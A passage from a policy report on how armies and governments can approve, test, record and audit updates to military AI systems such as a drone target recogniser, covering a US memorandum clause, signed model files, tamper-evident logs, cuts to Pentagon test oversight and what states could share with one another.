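This rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it never does it. A developer that can replace the recogniser on its own servers without asking would fail the test from the first day. The army could fix this by moving the model to its own computers and having the drones reject any file without a valid digital signature. The test office would sign each approved version with a secret key, so the developer could still write new versions but couldn't install them.

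The memorandum's words about approval could apply to all the verbs or only to "materially modify". If they apply only to modification, companies are barred from having the ability to shut down a system, even with permission. The official summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies approval to disabling, degrading and modifying alike. It also leaves out "materially" and calls for "prior" approval. A company following the summary would report every change, while one following the memorandum might report only a few.

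The memorandum doesn't define "materially". Even a ten-line patch can have large effects, so it's better to measure a patch's effect than to rely on a supplier's description of it as minor. Suppose the developer sends a security patch that should not affect recognition. The army runs the patched and unpatched versions on 10,000 stored images. If the results are identical, testers can be 95% confident that the patch changes the results for fewer than 1 in 3,300 similar images. If the results differ on 40 images, the army should test the patch as a new version. One or two differences might come from rounding in the arithmetic, so testers should examine them before blaming the developer.

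The clause has no exception for safety fixes. Suppose the developer discovers that the recogniser is labelling a common type of ambulance as a military truck. Correcting the error changes which vehicles analysts see as possible targets, so on any sensible reading the change is material and the developer must wait for approval. An urgent security fix could face the same delay. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* finds that the memorandum and an executive order signed three days earlier give companies competing instructions, because the government wants both stronger protection against cyberattack and faster adoption of AI.

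A contract could settle most of these cases in advance. For example, it could require the developer to report the fault at once, the duty officer to turn off the affected marks, and the army to approve the fix after a short test. That would work for the recogniser because the unit can manage without its marks for a night. A ship that relies on AI to stop missiles would need a tested spare version of the software.

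The clause doesn't require a retest before approval either, so an official could comply by approving an update after reading only the developer's release note. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but in a separate sentence that doesn't mention supplier changes. The duty to retest comes from other rules, such as Directive 3000.09 for weapons and the September 2026 instruction for most other software.

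The clause restricts only outsiders, so the department would not breach it by removing a safeguard from its own copy of a model. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

The clause could be awkward to enforce. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, so a single unapproved update might not be enough to require termination. Nguyen and Horowitz describe termination as the backstop, but it could also deprive troops of the system that the clause protects. Agency heads can therefore grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report these to two presidential advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't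 require them to tell Congress.

### Records that let investigators trace a change

After a mistake, investigators have to work back from a mark on a screen to the change that caused it. For the recogniser, the army could keep these records:

| Record | Example | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 19, its file fingerprint and display cut-off | Whether the drone was running the approved file |
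| Data | Footage from 3 to 16 September, and who labelled it | Whether wrong labels caused the error |
| Test results | Scores in each setting, including civilian lorries | Whether the fault was visible before release |
| Approver | Name, time and reasons | Who accepted a known weakness |
| Units affected | Six drones from 1 October, the other 54 from 3 October | Which marks to recheck |
| Incidents | A hut marked as a truck on 9 October | Whether anyone had already reported the problem |

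The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. If anyone changes even one number in the model, the code changes too. A version number doesn't reliably identify a file, because two different files can both be labeled "version 19".

Suppose a strike in October hits a civilian lorry that the recogniser had labelled as a military truck. The log shows that version 19 applied the label. Investigators run versions 18 and 19 on the stored video and find that only version 19 mislabels the lorry. Its training records include a batch of civilian lorries that someone had wrongly labelled as military trucks.

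The army now has to find any similar mistakes. The log records which version produced each result, so analysts can limit their search to two weeks of results. With 60 drones each filming 200 vehicles a day, that is 168,000 results. Without the version records, they might have to search a whole year's results, about 4.4 million.

People who made a mistake may want to change the record later. To make this harder, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone altered the September test results, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An office outside the programme should keep a copy of the log so that nobody can rebuild the whole log unnoticed. This guards against later changes, but it can't show that the entries were true in the first place.

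Secrecy keeps most people from seeing the full record. Developers may treat their training data as a trade secret, and armies hide how they use the model. The Pentagon's version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. This protected military plans, but Anthropic couldn't learn of a failure unless the Pentagon reported it.

Test results are sensitive too. If an enemy learned that the recogniser found only 30% of tanks in snow, it would know to move its tanks when it snows. An army can't publish such figures, but it can show them to a small, security-cleared team that works for neither the programme nor the supplier.

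### Who checks independently in the United States

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this work inside the Pentagon. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The proposed fiscal 2027 budget would cut its funding by about two-thirds.

Hegseth's order described the functions he was cutting as redundant and not required by law. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that the cuts will save money and critics' warning that they could lead to costly mistakes. According to sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project, also helped trigger the cuts.

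The Pentagon is partly right about duplication, because the military services also run their own tests. But a service that has spent years on a weapon has a reason to want good test results. The office can give a second opinion only if it has enough people to examine the evidence.

GAO has since examined the effects of the cuts and found that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (reported in Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Failing to record shortfalls is especially harmful when a system keeps changing. If nobody recorded that version 1 of the recogniser performed poorly in rain, testers may wrongly blame version 5 when analysts complain about the same problem.

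The 46 people left in the office can't check every update. The 1,040 updates a year in the earlier example of an army with 40 systems would come to about 23 for each of them, in addition to their work on ships, aircraft and missiles. They could audit a random sample instead. If testers had skipped a required test in one update out of ten, an audit of 22 updates would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such case:

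1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

Auditing a sample of updates could uncover a widespread problem with little work, though auditors would then have to look for the other cases. It would also give programmes a reason to keep good records, since they wouldn't know which updates the auditors would choose.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must write a department-wide framework with standards for model performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The act also requires a security policy that covers data poisoning, and the department must send Congress a certification before it eliminates certain cyber teams that support operational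 tests.

These requirements are statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But the Pentagon still writes the framework, and a weak standard could satisfy the act.

The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of the reviews for autonomous weapons. Members can then ask why officials skipped a review and what testing they did instead. These notices are less useful for overseeing later updates, because a weapon fielded under a waiver may change many times without needing another waiver.

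Britain relies mostly on checks inside its defence ministry. The ministry's outside ethics advisers comment on policy but don't approve individual systems or updates. The AI Security Institute could provide a more independent test because it belongs to a different part of government, but its role in evaluating military models is still at an early stage. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office can also investigate a programme after its system enters service.

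### What states could show one another

States could share some of this information with one another without revealing what their systems can do:

| What a state could share | What others could learn | What they could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Whether each update needs a regression test, and who runs it | Whether testers follow the procedure |
| Numbers of reviews | How often officials review changed systems and refuse approval | Whether the figures include secret systems |
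| Incident notices | That the state blames a fault for an attack and has withdrawn the version | Whether the attack was really an accident |

The Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed senior review is an example of the second kind of information. It showed outsiders that nobody had yet used the process, without revealing how any weapon performed. Similarly, if a state reported 200 reviews of updated systems and no refusals, others could ask how strict the reviews were.

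Incident notices could be the most useful in a crisis. If a faulty update made an uncrewed patrol boat fire on a foreign ship, a prompt explanation might keep the other side from treating the shooting as a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under a 1972 agreement, exchanging information about incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. A notice could give the time, place and action taken without describing the software fault in enough detail for an enemy to exploit it.

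A state could also publish the fingerprint of its test report on the day it approves a system. If the state later showed the report to an ally or an international investigator, they could check that nobody had rewritten it. They still couldn't tell whether the tests were done honestly, or whether the drones were running the version the report described.

States would find it very hard to verify one another's claims about software. Inspectors can count missile launchers, which are difficult to hide or replace, but a drone can be running a different model within an hour of passing inspection and look exactly the same. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check the files on every drone repeatedly. To judge whether an approved version was safe, they would also need the training data and detailed test results, which would reveal the system's weaknesses. Few armies would give such material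 to a possible enemy, as Türkiye's objection at the UN talks in September suggests.
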